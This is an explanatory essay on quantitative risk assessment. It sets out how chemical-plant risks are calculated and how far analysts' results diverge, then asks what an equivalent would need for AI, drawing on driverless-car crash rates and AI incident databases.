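# Quantitative risk assessment for AI without physical hazard models

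## How the risk of a chemical plant is calculated

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) estimates how often accidents at a hazardous installation will happen and how much harm they will do. An analyst lists the possible accidents, assigns each a yearly frequency and a consequence, and adds up the resulting risks. Engineers apply QRA to chemical works, nuclear power stations and pipelines, where the worst accidents are so rare that a site's own history provides almost no data on them. A typical result is that a plant has one chance in a million per year of killing a person who lives at a particular spot near its fence.

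Regulators use such figures mainly to decide how close hazardous sites and other buildings may be to each other. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began advising local authorities on building near hazardous sites in 1972, and a framework of controls followed the 1974 disaster at the Flixborough chemical works. According to HSE, a 1996 European directive then introduced the practice across the EU.

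Analysts calculate the risk of a chemical plant from a failure-frequency database and a hazard model. The database records how often a type of equipment fails, based on many similar items. The hazard model computes the harm that a release of energy or poison would cause at a given place. AI has neither in general form, yet people increasingly want a risk figure for it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme in which developers would calculate the risks of their models and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Anyone who models AI risk needs substitutes for the plant analyst's failure records and physics.

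### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk that most analysts work from is that of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their view, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a line in a table, a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

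R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to both a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier.

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with a full probability distribution over damage, because they think the common definition, probability times consequence, is misleading. An accident that kills one person every thousand years and one that kills a thousand people every million years both average one death per thousand years, but few communities would regard them as the same problem. To build the distribution, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities starting from the worst. This gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still describes risk as a probability distribution over outcomes.

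Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper also addresses a problem that matters a good deal for AI, which is that the list of scenarios is always finite. Critics of an early study of nuclear reactors had objected that they were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a category for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. One piece of evidence about that category is always available, namely that nothing in it has happened yet. Garrick later still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

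They also distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, which anyone can in principle count. A probability is a degree of belief, and it can apply to something that has never happened. On this view, probabilities are meant for cases where data is scarce, so a shortage of data is no reason to avoid them. But a number that summarises thousands of vessels looks the same as one that summarises someone's opinion, so a reader of any risk figure needs to know which kind went into it.

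### From a broken vessel to a death

British risk assessments usually take equipment failure rates from HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), a handbook for the agency's inspectors. The catastrophic failure rate for an ordinary pressure vessel is normally set at 2 in a million per year of use. Half of that allows for outside causes such as vehicle impacts, floods and lightning. Holes are more common, with rates of 5 in a million for a hole 50 mm across and 40 in a million for one 6 mm across.

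The evidence for the figure of 2 in a million is thin. HSE's specialists derived it in the early 1980s for chlorine tanks, and inspectores use it as a starting point for other pressure vessels. A 1983 trade survey of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) tanks provides a check. It covered 280,000 vessel-years and found no catastrophic failures, from which HSE's analysts inferred a rate below 2.5 in a million. At that rate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no failures in a record of that length. Extending the record to 1992, assuming no further failures, lowered the estimate to 0.94 in a million. HSE kept the figure of 2 in a million, partly because 95% of the LPG tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones might behave differently.

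Failure rates from other sources in HSE's bibliography range from about 0.03 in a million, for LPG tanks in Europe, to 95 in a million, in an American handbook. The sources cover different vessels and probably define failure differently, so the true disagreement is smaller than this range suggests. Two reviews of the HSE rates in 2006 nevertheless recommended keeping them. Where there are no data, a specialist sets the rate by judgement and records the reasons.

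The records also need to be kept up to date. HSE's *Update of pipeline failure rates for land use planning assessments* replaced operating data that were over ten years old, and HSE has recalculated the aircraft crash rate using data from 1990 to 2013.

A vessel can empty at once or leak slowly, so the analyst picks a few representative releases. *Guidance on Technical Land-Use Planning Advice* (2026), a draft for public consultation from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), uses three for a fixed LPG tank: the entire contents escape instantly (0.5 in a million per year), the entire contents escape over ten minutes (also 0.5 in a million per year), or gas leaks through the largest connection for half an hour (100 in a million per year). Each release can have several outcomes. After an instant release, the gas has a 70% chance of igniting immediately and causing a fireball, which gives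 a fireball frequency of 0.35 in a million per year. In the other 30% of cases the gas ignites late. HSA assumes that 40% of these late ignitions cause a vapour cloud explosion (0.06 in a million per year) and 60% cause a flash fire (0.09 in a million per year).

For a toxic gas, a dispersion model computes the concentration at each point downwind. HSA assumes typical daytime conditions with a wind of 5 metres per second for 80% of the time, and calmer night conditions with a wind of 2 metres per second for the other 20%. Wind directions come from the nearest suitable weather station. The analyst also chooses a roughness for the ground, because trees and buildings stir the air.

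For explosions, HSA uses a different model, the "multi-energy" method from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In this method, the strength of a blast depends on how much of the cloud lies among pipes, vessels and other obstacles. The analyst typically assumes that 20% of the cloud is in these areas and assigns that part a much stronger blast than the rest.

**Who dies of it.** The link from dose to death is a probit equation, a straight-line fit to dose-response data. For ammonia, with the concentration *C* in parts per million and the time *t* in minutes, HSA gives

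Probit = −17.1141 + 0.99 ln(C^2.02 × t)

A probit of 5 means that half the people exposed die, and a probit of 2.67 means that 1% die. For a half-hour exposure, the equation gives a concentration of about 3,700 parts per million to kill 1% of people and about 11,800 to kill half. Because the exponent on concentration is about 2, doubling the concentration does about as much harm as quadrupling the exposure time.

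HSA assumes that a standard resident is always at home and spends 90% of the time indoors, where gas enters at a rate of 2 or 2.5 air changes an hour. For blast, it assumes that the home is a two-storey brick house. To estimate deaths in a whole neighbourhood, the analyst also needs to know how many people live and work in each place.

### An illustration: ten ammonia vessels

Suppose a site has ten ammonia vessels, each with HSE's normal rupture rate of 2 in a million per year. The wind blows towards a certain house one-tenth of the time, and a person in that house has a 0.5 chance of dying if the cloud arrives. These last two numbers are invented; a real analyst would take them from the weather station and the probit equation. Then the risk to that person is

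10 × 0.000002 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000001 per year

or one in a million. A real study would add the smaller leaks, the two kinds of weather and the hours spent outdoors, but each of them enters through the same kind of multiplication.

The analyst repeats this for every point on a map and joins the points of equal risk to draw an individual-risk contour. The contour does not depend on how many people live in the area, so it does not show how many an accident could kill. For that, the analyst needs a second output, the F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N).

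Let the house be one of a small group with 40 residents, and put an estate with 240 residents in another direction, with the same 0.5 chance of death:

| Wind blows towards | Share of the time | Frequency, per million years | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group of houses | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |
| The estate | 0.05 | 1 | 120 |
| Open fields | 0.85 | 17 | 0 |

The F-N curve for this site shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. That frequency is 3 in a million for N from 1 to 20, 1 in a million for N from 21 to 120, and zero above 120. Someone on the estate has half the individual risk of someone in the house, yet the estate accounts for three-quarters of the expected deaths.

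### What the figures decide

Planners use the contours to decide what can be built near a plant. In Britain, HSE draws three around each site, at 10, 1 and 0.3 chances in a million per year of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed and kill about 1% of them. It then advises for or against each proposed building based on its zone and who would use it. HSE would not object to a factory in any zone. It advises against houses in the inner zone, primary schools in the inner and middle zones, and large hospitals or football grounds in any of the three. The planning authority makes the final decision and may overrule the advice.

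In Ireland, the contours show the risk of death itself, at 10, 1 and 0.1 in a million. HSA also caps the risk from a new plant at 1 in a million for a member of the public and 5 in a million for a person at a workplace outside the plant's fence. The risk at the house in the illustration is exactly at the limit for the public.

HSA judges the F-N curve by a different criterion, based on HSE's 2001 proposal that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it would happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSA multiplies each frequency, in chances per million per year, by the number of deaths and adds the results. HSE's limit works out to 200 × 50 = 10,000, and HSA always advises against a development that scores above that. A risk that scores below 100 is acceptable. In between, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further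 safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ten ammonia vessels score 2 × 20 + 1 × 120 = 160, just inside this middle band.

Failure frequencies also let engineers measure the value of a safeguard. In the HSE tables, a refrigerated tank with a single wall fails catastrophically 40 times per million vessel-years, and one with a double wall 0.5 times. An engineer can weigh this eightyfold reduction against the price of the second wall, though the estimate comes from event trees and expert judgement rather than a count of failed tanks. The vessels in the illustration cause on average 0.00016 deaths a year, or about 0.005 over thirty years, so no safeguard on them can prevent more deaths than that on average.

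### What the physics contributes

Analysts estimate failure rates by counting past failures and using judgement. They use physics to calculate what happens after a vessel breaks, which gives them several results that would be hard to get any other way.

A physical model lets analysts apply the results of small tests to full-scale accidents. They don't have to burst a full ammonia tank to estimate the effects, because the same laws govern small and large releases. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so an explosion with eight times the energy produces that pressure twice as far away. An experimenter can therefore measure a modest explosion in a field and estimate the effects of a much bigger one. Gas clouds are harder to scale, but mass is still conserved and air still dilutes them.

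Physics also limits the worst case, because a tank cannot release more than it holds. HSE uses this limit by basing its zones on the largest quantity that a site's legal consent allows, regardless of how much is in the tanks on a given day. The gas thins as it travels, so the analyst does not need to assess the risk beyond some distance.

The way ammonia spreads after a release doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and it doesn't change because an earlier release hurt nobody. A saboteur could make a vessel fail more often than the rate given in the tables, but would not affect how the gas spreads afterwards. The dispersion model would therefore remain usable even though the failure frequency had become worthless.

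The physics leaves plenty of room for judgement. HSA assumes that the weather is one of two kinds, that people spend 90% of their time indoors, and that 20% of a cloud is among the pipes. These are conventions, which HSA fixes so that similar sites get similar advice. HSA describes its approach as less comprehensive than a full QRA, but even in full QRAs, competent teams can reach quite different answers for the same plant.

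### What is missing for AI

The table below goes through the same steps for a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or a coding agent.

| Step | Chemical plant | General-purpose AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | Ruptures, leaks of set sizes, fires | Anything users can turn the model to, with no closed list |
| Failure frequency | Many vessel-years on similar equipment | Short records, often on versions no longer in use |
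| Size of release | Tonnes, up to a known maximum | No natural quantity and no inventory to cap it |
| Dispersion or blast | Equations for gas and pressure | A path through people's choices and other people's defences |
| Dose and death | Probit equations | No general relation between what a model produces and the harm that follows |
| Population exposed | People living and working at mapped distances | Users or conversations, which may not include the victims |

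These gaps are wider for some systems than for others. A driverless car does damage by colliding with things, and its operator can count both the crashes and the miles driven. The gaps are widest when a model outputs information or computer code and the harm comes later, through someone else's actions.

Developers do measure what an AI model can do, which resembles the size of a release. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published attempts at risk estimation stop there. They argue that a capability is a source of risk and that its score is an input to a risk model. The risk model's output would have to be in units of harm and likelihood. Knowing that a tank holds ammonia identifies the hazard, but the risk also depends on the distance to the nearest house. For AI, the equivalent of distance includes who wants to do harm, which target they choose and how well it is defended.

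The people involved also adapt, a complication that the plant calculation can usually ignore. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent messages to obtain passwords. The attacker learns from the first hundred failures how to write the next message, so the attempts are not independent trials with the same chance of success, as a simple model would assume. A success rate estimated from the early attempts therefore understates the chance of an eventual breach. Ordinary users also adapt, though less deliberately. After a model has been right for a month, they trust it more and check its work less.

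Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI because models are replaced so quickly. In 2017, HSE's inspectors could still use a failure rate from the early 1980s because pressure vessels built to the same standard can be treated as the same object for this purpose. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new version can have abilities and faults that the old one lacked. By the time a record is long enough to support a frequency, it may describe a product that nobody uses. Analysts could pool several versions, as they pool tanks, but they would need some reason to believe that the versions fail alike. Engineers can give such a reason for steel equipment, but Touzet and colleagues note that AI developers have no comparable blueprint, since training fits a model's internal structure to data and no one designs it part by part.

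Copies of a single version raise the opposite problem of being too much alike. Ten ammonia tanks mostly fail one at a time, and where one failure might make a neighbouring tank fail, HSE has a rough correction of one-eighth of the basic failure rate. A flaw in an AI model, however, is present in every copy. Touzet and colleagues list such dependencies between events among the main technical obstacles to putting numbers on AI risk, along with the shortage of historical data and the lack of test environments close to real use. To measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm, the analyst also has to know how often people would have succeeded without it, and that baseline can be missing.

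Two substitutes have emerged for the missing records and physics. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, for example on hacking exercises or laboratory questions. Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. Good practice includes training the specialists to judge their own confidence and choosing a panel with varied backgrounds. Touzet and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, in which specialists see how a model performed on an evaluation and estimate how likely a particular step towards harm becomes when someone has a model that capable.

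## Seven risk analyses of the same ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams separately calculated the risk of one ammonia store. The teams were experienced and included HSE, TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. All seven worked from the same plant documents, joined the same site visit and received the same answers to their questions. The EU helped fund the exercise, known as ASSURANCE, to learn where the uncertainty in risk figures comes from.

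An earlier exercise, run from 1988 to 1990 with eleven teams, had not answered that question. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, those teams also analysed an ammonia plant, with a ship terminal and a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. In the later exercise, the organisers compared the teams' work after each stage, then had the teams recalculate selected accidents using common assumptions.

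*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) is the final report. The store had a refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and trucks. The death tolls below are for a partly fictional setting. The organisers altered the plant's surroundings and weather to keep it anonymous, and they assumed more people lived nearby than really did so that differences between the teams' results would show up.

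### How often the same pipe breaks

Six of the seven teams computed frequencies. Their first estimates for the same failure differed by a factor of up to roughly 10,000. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest after the teams recalculated using common assumptions.

| Accident | First estimates, per million years | Ratio | Ratio after recalculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
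| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe at a pressurised tank | 0.034 to 230 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture of one of the ten pressurised tanks | 0.5 to 13 | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 3,100 |

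For the 10-inch pipe, the teams roughly agreed on how often a metre of pipe fails. Their rates were all between about 0.1 and 0.2 per million years. They disagreed about what to multiply the rate by. One team counted 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year:

100 × 0.1 × 20/8,760 ≈ 0.02 per million years

Another team counted 900 metres of pipe in constant use and took the higher rate, which gives 180. The highest estimate, 400, came from a team that considered only 10 metres of pipe but added damage from outside impacts, which accounted for most of its total.

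Lauridsen and colleagues found similar causes elsewhere. Teams chose different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Only some included valves and flanges, and only some applied a correction for corrosion and vibration. The teams also interpreted the design of the refrigerated tank differently.

The organisers then fixed the length of every pipe at 10 metres and set common figures for hours of use and number of deliveries. This reduced the spread for the 10-inch pipe from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the new range as mostly one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. This slightly understates the remaining spread. The estimates for the ship's unloading arm still differed by a factor of 600, and those for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team's figure rose more than six-hundredfold.

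The estimates for the truck arm stayed so uncertain because one team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Data existed only for the first. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses affected its result more than the data did. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, but it isn't obviously wrong, since drivers do sometimes pull away with a hose attached. An analyst who leaves out a cause for lack of data is in effect assuming that its frequency is zero.

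The teams agreed more on the order of the accidents than on their frequencies. All six teams that computed probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. Four ranked accidents involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and the other two chose pipe ruptures. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "good consensus", which is fair for the least likely accidents but overstates the agreement about the most likely. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of computing probabilities, ranked the truck-tank rupture among the most likely accidents.

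### How far the gas reaches

The teams also calculated the distance at which ammonia would thin to 6,200 parts per million, the level that French planners treat as fatal to 1% of people over half an hour. (HSE's probit equation puts that level at about 3,700, so the threshold is also open to dispute.) In calm weather, their estimates ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres for the rupture of one pressurised tank, and from 65 to 10,000 metres for a ship's tank.

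A ship's tank would spill refrigerated ammonia onto water, where some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams consulted published experiments, but their estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. The organisers acknowledged that this was a real gap in knowledge.

For the refrigerated tank on land, the problem was instead that the teams had not agreed what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held, so ammonia could escape only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed 40% of the roof failed. The resulting distances ran from 250 to 4,755 metres, although every team that modelled the gas used the same basic kind of dispersion model.

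The teams' results were much closer where the physics was familiar and the accident well defined. They agreed on the share of pressurised ammonia that turns to vapour on release. For a broken 20-inch pipe at the refrigerated tank, they all used Bernoulli's equation, the standard relation between pressure and flow, and estimated release rates between 1,100 and 2,500 kilograms per second. The estimates differed because the teams chose different coefficients for friction and narrowing at the break.

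### What a planner would have received

The contour for a risk of one in a million per year lay, on average, 820 metres from the plant in one team's results and 1,676 metres in another's. At ten in a million, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The twofold difference in the outer contour is modest compared with the disagreements over single accidents, although it means the larger zone covers about four times as much land. Adding up many accidents reduces the effect of any one odd estimate, and risk usually falls steeply with distance, so even a large error in frequency may not move the contour very far.

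The F-N curves differed more. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, they ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10 deaths, so every team that drew a curve found the imaginary site unacceptable. They agreed because the organisers had exaggerated the nearby population. With fewer people, some curves might well have fallen below the limit and others above it.

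Analysts commonly sort the uncertainty in such results into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input numbers, such as a failure rate. Model uncertainty concerns the form of the calculation, such as whether a dispersion model treats the gas as heavier than air. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Lauridsen and colleagues could measure only parameter uncertainty, because the teams had broken the accidents down into such different events that nobody could run two teams' models on identical inputs and compare the outputs.

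They also found the three types awkward, because so much of the spread came from analysts' choices about which database to trust, where a pipe begins and how cautious to be. They call this "operational" uncertainty, and they think scenario definitions and input assumptions were probably its most important source. A single team is unlikely to notice it. In an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' error ranges for their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams.

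### Agreement by guideline

One remedy is to tell analysts which assumptions to make. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant and asked participants to follow national guidelines known as the coloured books. All of them departed from the books somewhere, because of their software, for convenience or on principle. Even so, their results mostly fell within one order of magnitude, which Ale and colleagues considered a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. The results differed more where methods were less established. Ale and colleagues doubted that the spread could shrink much further unless the law required analysts to follow the books.

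Part of this agreement arises because the analysts follow the books. If the books give a rupture frequency that is ten times too low, five analysts who follow them will all be wrong by the same factor. Common figures still help a planner who wants to treat similar sites alike, but close agreement between results is not evidence that they are right.

Later exercises have not improved much on ASSURANCE. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, asked regulators from central and eastern Europe to review a single finished study of a Hungarian plant. Their assessments varied at least as much as those of teams that start from nothing. For the worst accident, the rupture of a rail wagon of sulphur dioxide, the reviewers wanted a frequency about 100 times higher than the study's. The consultant who had supplied the original frequencies objected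 that existing data probably could not support some of the reviewers' numbers. Hardly anyone questioned the time that staff would need to stop a leak, though it turned out to affect the result more than other inputs did.

*Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station. One team put more than 20 accidents in the red zone of its risk table and another put all of its accidents in the green, partly because they had divided the scales differently. The first results were so hard to compare that the organisers added a second round with four precisely defined leaks. For a leak inside the compressor building, the teams estimated similar release rates, from 0.83 to 1.37 kilograms per second, but explosion pressures from 0.2 to 12 bar. The team with the lowest pressure assumed that the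 walls would give way early and relieve it, while the team with the highest assumed strong walls.

### Testing the models outdoors

None of these exercises could show which team was right, because the accidents were imaginary. Gas dispersion predictions, however, can be checked by releasing gas and measuring it. In 2015 and 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners did this with chlorine at the Dugway Proving Ground, a military test site, in the Jack Rabbit II trials. Fox, Hanna and colleagues (2022) introduce the trials and the accompanying comparison of 17 widely used models in *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments*.

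Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019) note that accidental releases of toxic gas in American towns had caused fewer than ten casualties each, while models often predicted far more. The organisers asked whether the models were wrong or people were running them wrongly.

The crews released between 5 and 20 tons of chlorine at a time, and scientists in seven countries ran the models with specified weather and emissions. Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models*, examined three of the nine releases at distances of up to 11 kilometres. Predictions of the peak concentration were generally within a factor of two of the measurements. But at any one distance, the highest prediction was about 30 times the lowest, with the measured value in between. Five or six of the models did consistently better than the rest. The test site was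 flat desert, which absorbs little chlorine; soil and plants elsewhere would remove more.

So the models did reasonably well when the analysts had good inputs, which suggests that the inputs caused much of the trouble. *Summary of results from the Jack Rabbit III international model inter-comparison exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) supports this. It covers 26 sets of predictions for older ammonia field trials in Nevada and Sweden. In one Nevada trial, instruments 800 metres away had measured 8,790 parts per million, and the predictions ranged from 569 to 17,672. The organisers traced the lowest figure to a program designed for much larger areas, which made the cloud too wide and therefore too thin at its centre. Five groups used the same program, PHAST, but their results differed, and some were off from the measurements by a factor of two for Nevada and ten for Sweden. The groups'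 results differed mainly because some had described the escaping ammonia as pure vapour and others as a mixture of vapour and liquid.

A model that has passed a field test may also do worse in ordinary use. Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software*, compared three programs on one of the Nevada trials and then on typical accidents from Dutch risk assessments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the disagreement between PHAST and ALOHA, another common program, was about 0.3 for the trial and 0.7 for a tank that empties over ten minutes in calm weather. ALOHA gave lower concentrations than PHAST for the trial but higher ones for the accidents. The researchers ran PHAST on the trial with the settings its developer had found most accurate for that case, but used the default settings for the accidents, as a working analyst often would.

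The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005 exposed a bigger error in blast prediction. Petrol overflowed from a storage tank, and its vapour spread over nearby lanes and car parks before it ignited. Official investigators estimated blast pressures of 700 to 1,000 millibars in the car parks, where a method in common use would have predicted 20 to 50. The multi-energy method and similar models predict a strong blast only among obstacles, and analysts would normally have treated a car park as open ground. Later research suggested that trees and undergrowth along the lanes had strengthened the blast, because they can speed up a flame much as pipework does. Engineers disagree about whether the cloud also detonated.

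Agreement between analysts would not have revealed this, because they shared the same wrong assumption. But investigators could work out the blast pressures from crushed cars and broken buildings, and researchers could then test their explanation by igniting gas among real trees.

### What analysts of AI could borrow

A comparison like ASSURANCE doesn't require physics. Several teams could estimate the same AI risk from the same documents, compare their assumptions and then calculate again. This would probably help, since equations could not have resolved ambiguities in ASSURANCE such as the length of a pipe and the meaning of "rupture". A scenario such as "a model helps someone disable a hospital's computers" is also ambiguous. The teams would have to settle how long the outage lasts, when to count several attempts as one, and whether to include attacks that would have succeeded without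 the model. If a developer publishes only one team's figure, readers can't tell how much these choices matter, even if the error bars were calculated carefully.

Once the teams have agreed on definitions, they face the harder problem of estimating how many people would attempt an attack with a better AI model. Engineers who disagree about how much ammonia evaporates from water can spill some and measure it, but analysts have no similar experiment, because the number of attempts depends on would-be attackers who may never come to anyone's attention. Analysts can test parts of the chain, such as how well the model performs a hacking task or how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. The lesson from PHAST applies directly to these tests, which should use the model, settings and tools that people will actually use.

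A regulator could still write the equivalent of the coloured books for AI and would probably get consistent figures fairly soon. These figures might help it compare developers or safeguards. It should be much more cautious about using them to decide whether a model's risk falls below a fixed limit, because a mistake in the books would shift every developer's figure in the same direction.

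## Driverless-car crash records and the AI incident databases

The obvious source of figures for an official handbook of AI failure rates, similar to the Dutch coloured books, is the record of past incidents. Volunteers and international bodies have catalogued thousands of harmful events involving AI, and companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report their crashes.

Failure reports yield a failure rate only if four conditions hold. Everyone who reports has to define failure the same way. The reports have to cover nearly all failures, or a known share of them. Someone has to measure exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur, because the rate is failures divided by exposure. And the items have to stay similar enough that last year's rate still applies next year. HSE's rupture rate for pressure vessels meets these conditions reasonably well. Among AI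 systems, driverless cars come closest to meeting them.

### Crashes per million miles

California collects the collision reports and mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for driverless cars. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a company that tests these cars on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days and file its total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies nationwide to report crashes too.

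Waymo, the largest operator, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Its regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
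| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's analysts take the company's crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. They take human crashes from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Both rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Counting the collision between two human drivers once would make Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it is.

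People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and it may not fit these cities. The conclusion would still hold without it, with a human rate of about 2.6 per million miles and a Waymo rate about 74% lower.

The certainty of the rates depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had. Its percentages imply about 183 crashes with an injury and only 3 with a serious injury or death. Waymo computes its intervals with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For 183 crashes, the 95% interval is 157 to 212, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. For 3 crashes, it is 0.6 to 8.8, or between one serious crash per 440 million miles and one per 31 million. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, so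 Waymo's cars almost certainly do better, but it is hard to say by how much. The count of 3 could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, has made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds that the cars had 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate reports, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

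The other reported crashes were mostly trivial. Until a 2025 amendment, the federal reporting order counted a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot as a crash. In 41% of Waymo's collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Results can therefore depend heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo finds 90% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes and years, but neither can be treated as the overall crash rate.

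Quartz (2026) reports other objections from analysts, who say that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the data comes from the company itself. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow, and Waymo's analysts cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes hourly mileage for human drivers. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and people in old cars. Old cars probably explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

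Waymo's crash rates have also stayed well below the human ones as the fleet changed. In a comparison by Kusano and colleagues at 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate. It is now 82% below, and less than 3% of the miles behind that figure come from the earlier period. Waymo also reported 82% at 170 million miles and again, in June 2026, at 220 million, but these two figures add less independent evidence because most of their miles are also in the latest total.

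Exposure data are incomplete even for driverless cars. IIHS notes that companies don't have to report how many of their miles were driverless, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. California requires mileage reports from companies that are testing, according to Abraham and colleagues, whose own mileage data ends in November 2024. To calculate a national crash rate in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had to estimate mileage from an industry association's annual estimates, Waymo's announcements and a guess at Waymo's market share. They arrived at about 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. NHTSA's crash count rose from 537 to 1,021, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

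Driverless cars appear to have improved, although the number of crashes alone would make them look worse. The improvement may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the 2025 amendment raised the amount of damage at which a crash must be reported, and some crashes may no longer be recorded.

### How an event gets into a database

No regulator collects comparable reports about AI in general. The best-known substitutes are two public databases built mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor began in 2018, relies on volunteers to submit articles and human editors to sort them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to pick out relevant events from a news service. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards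 in the OECD monitor.

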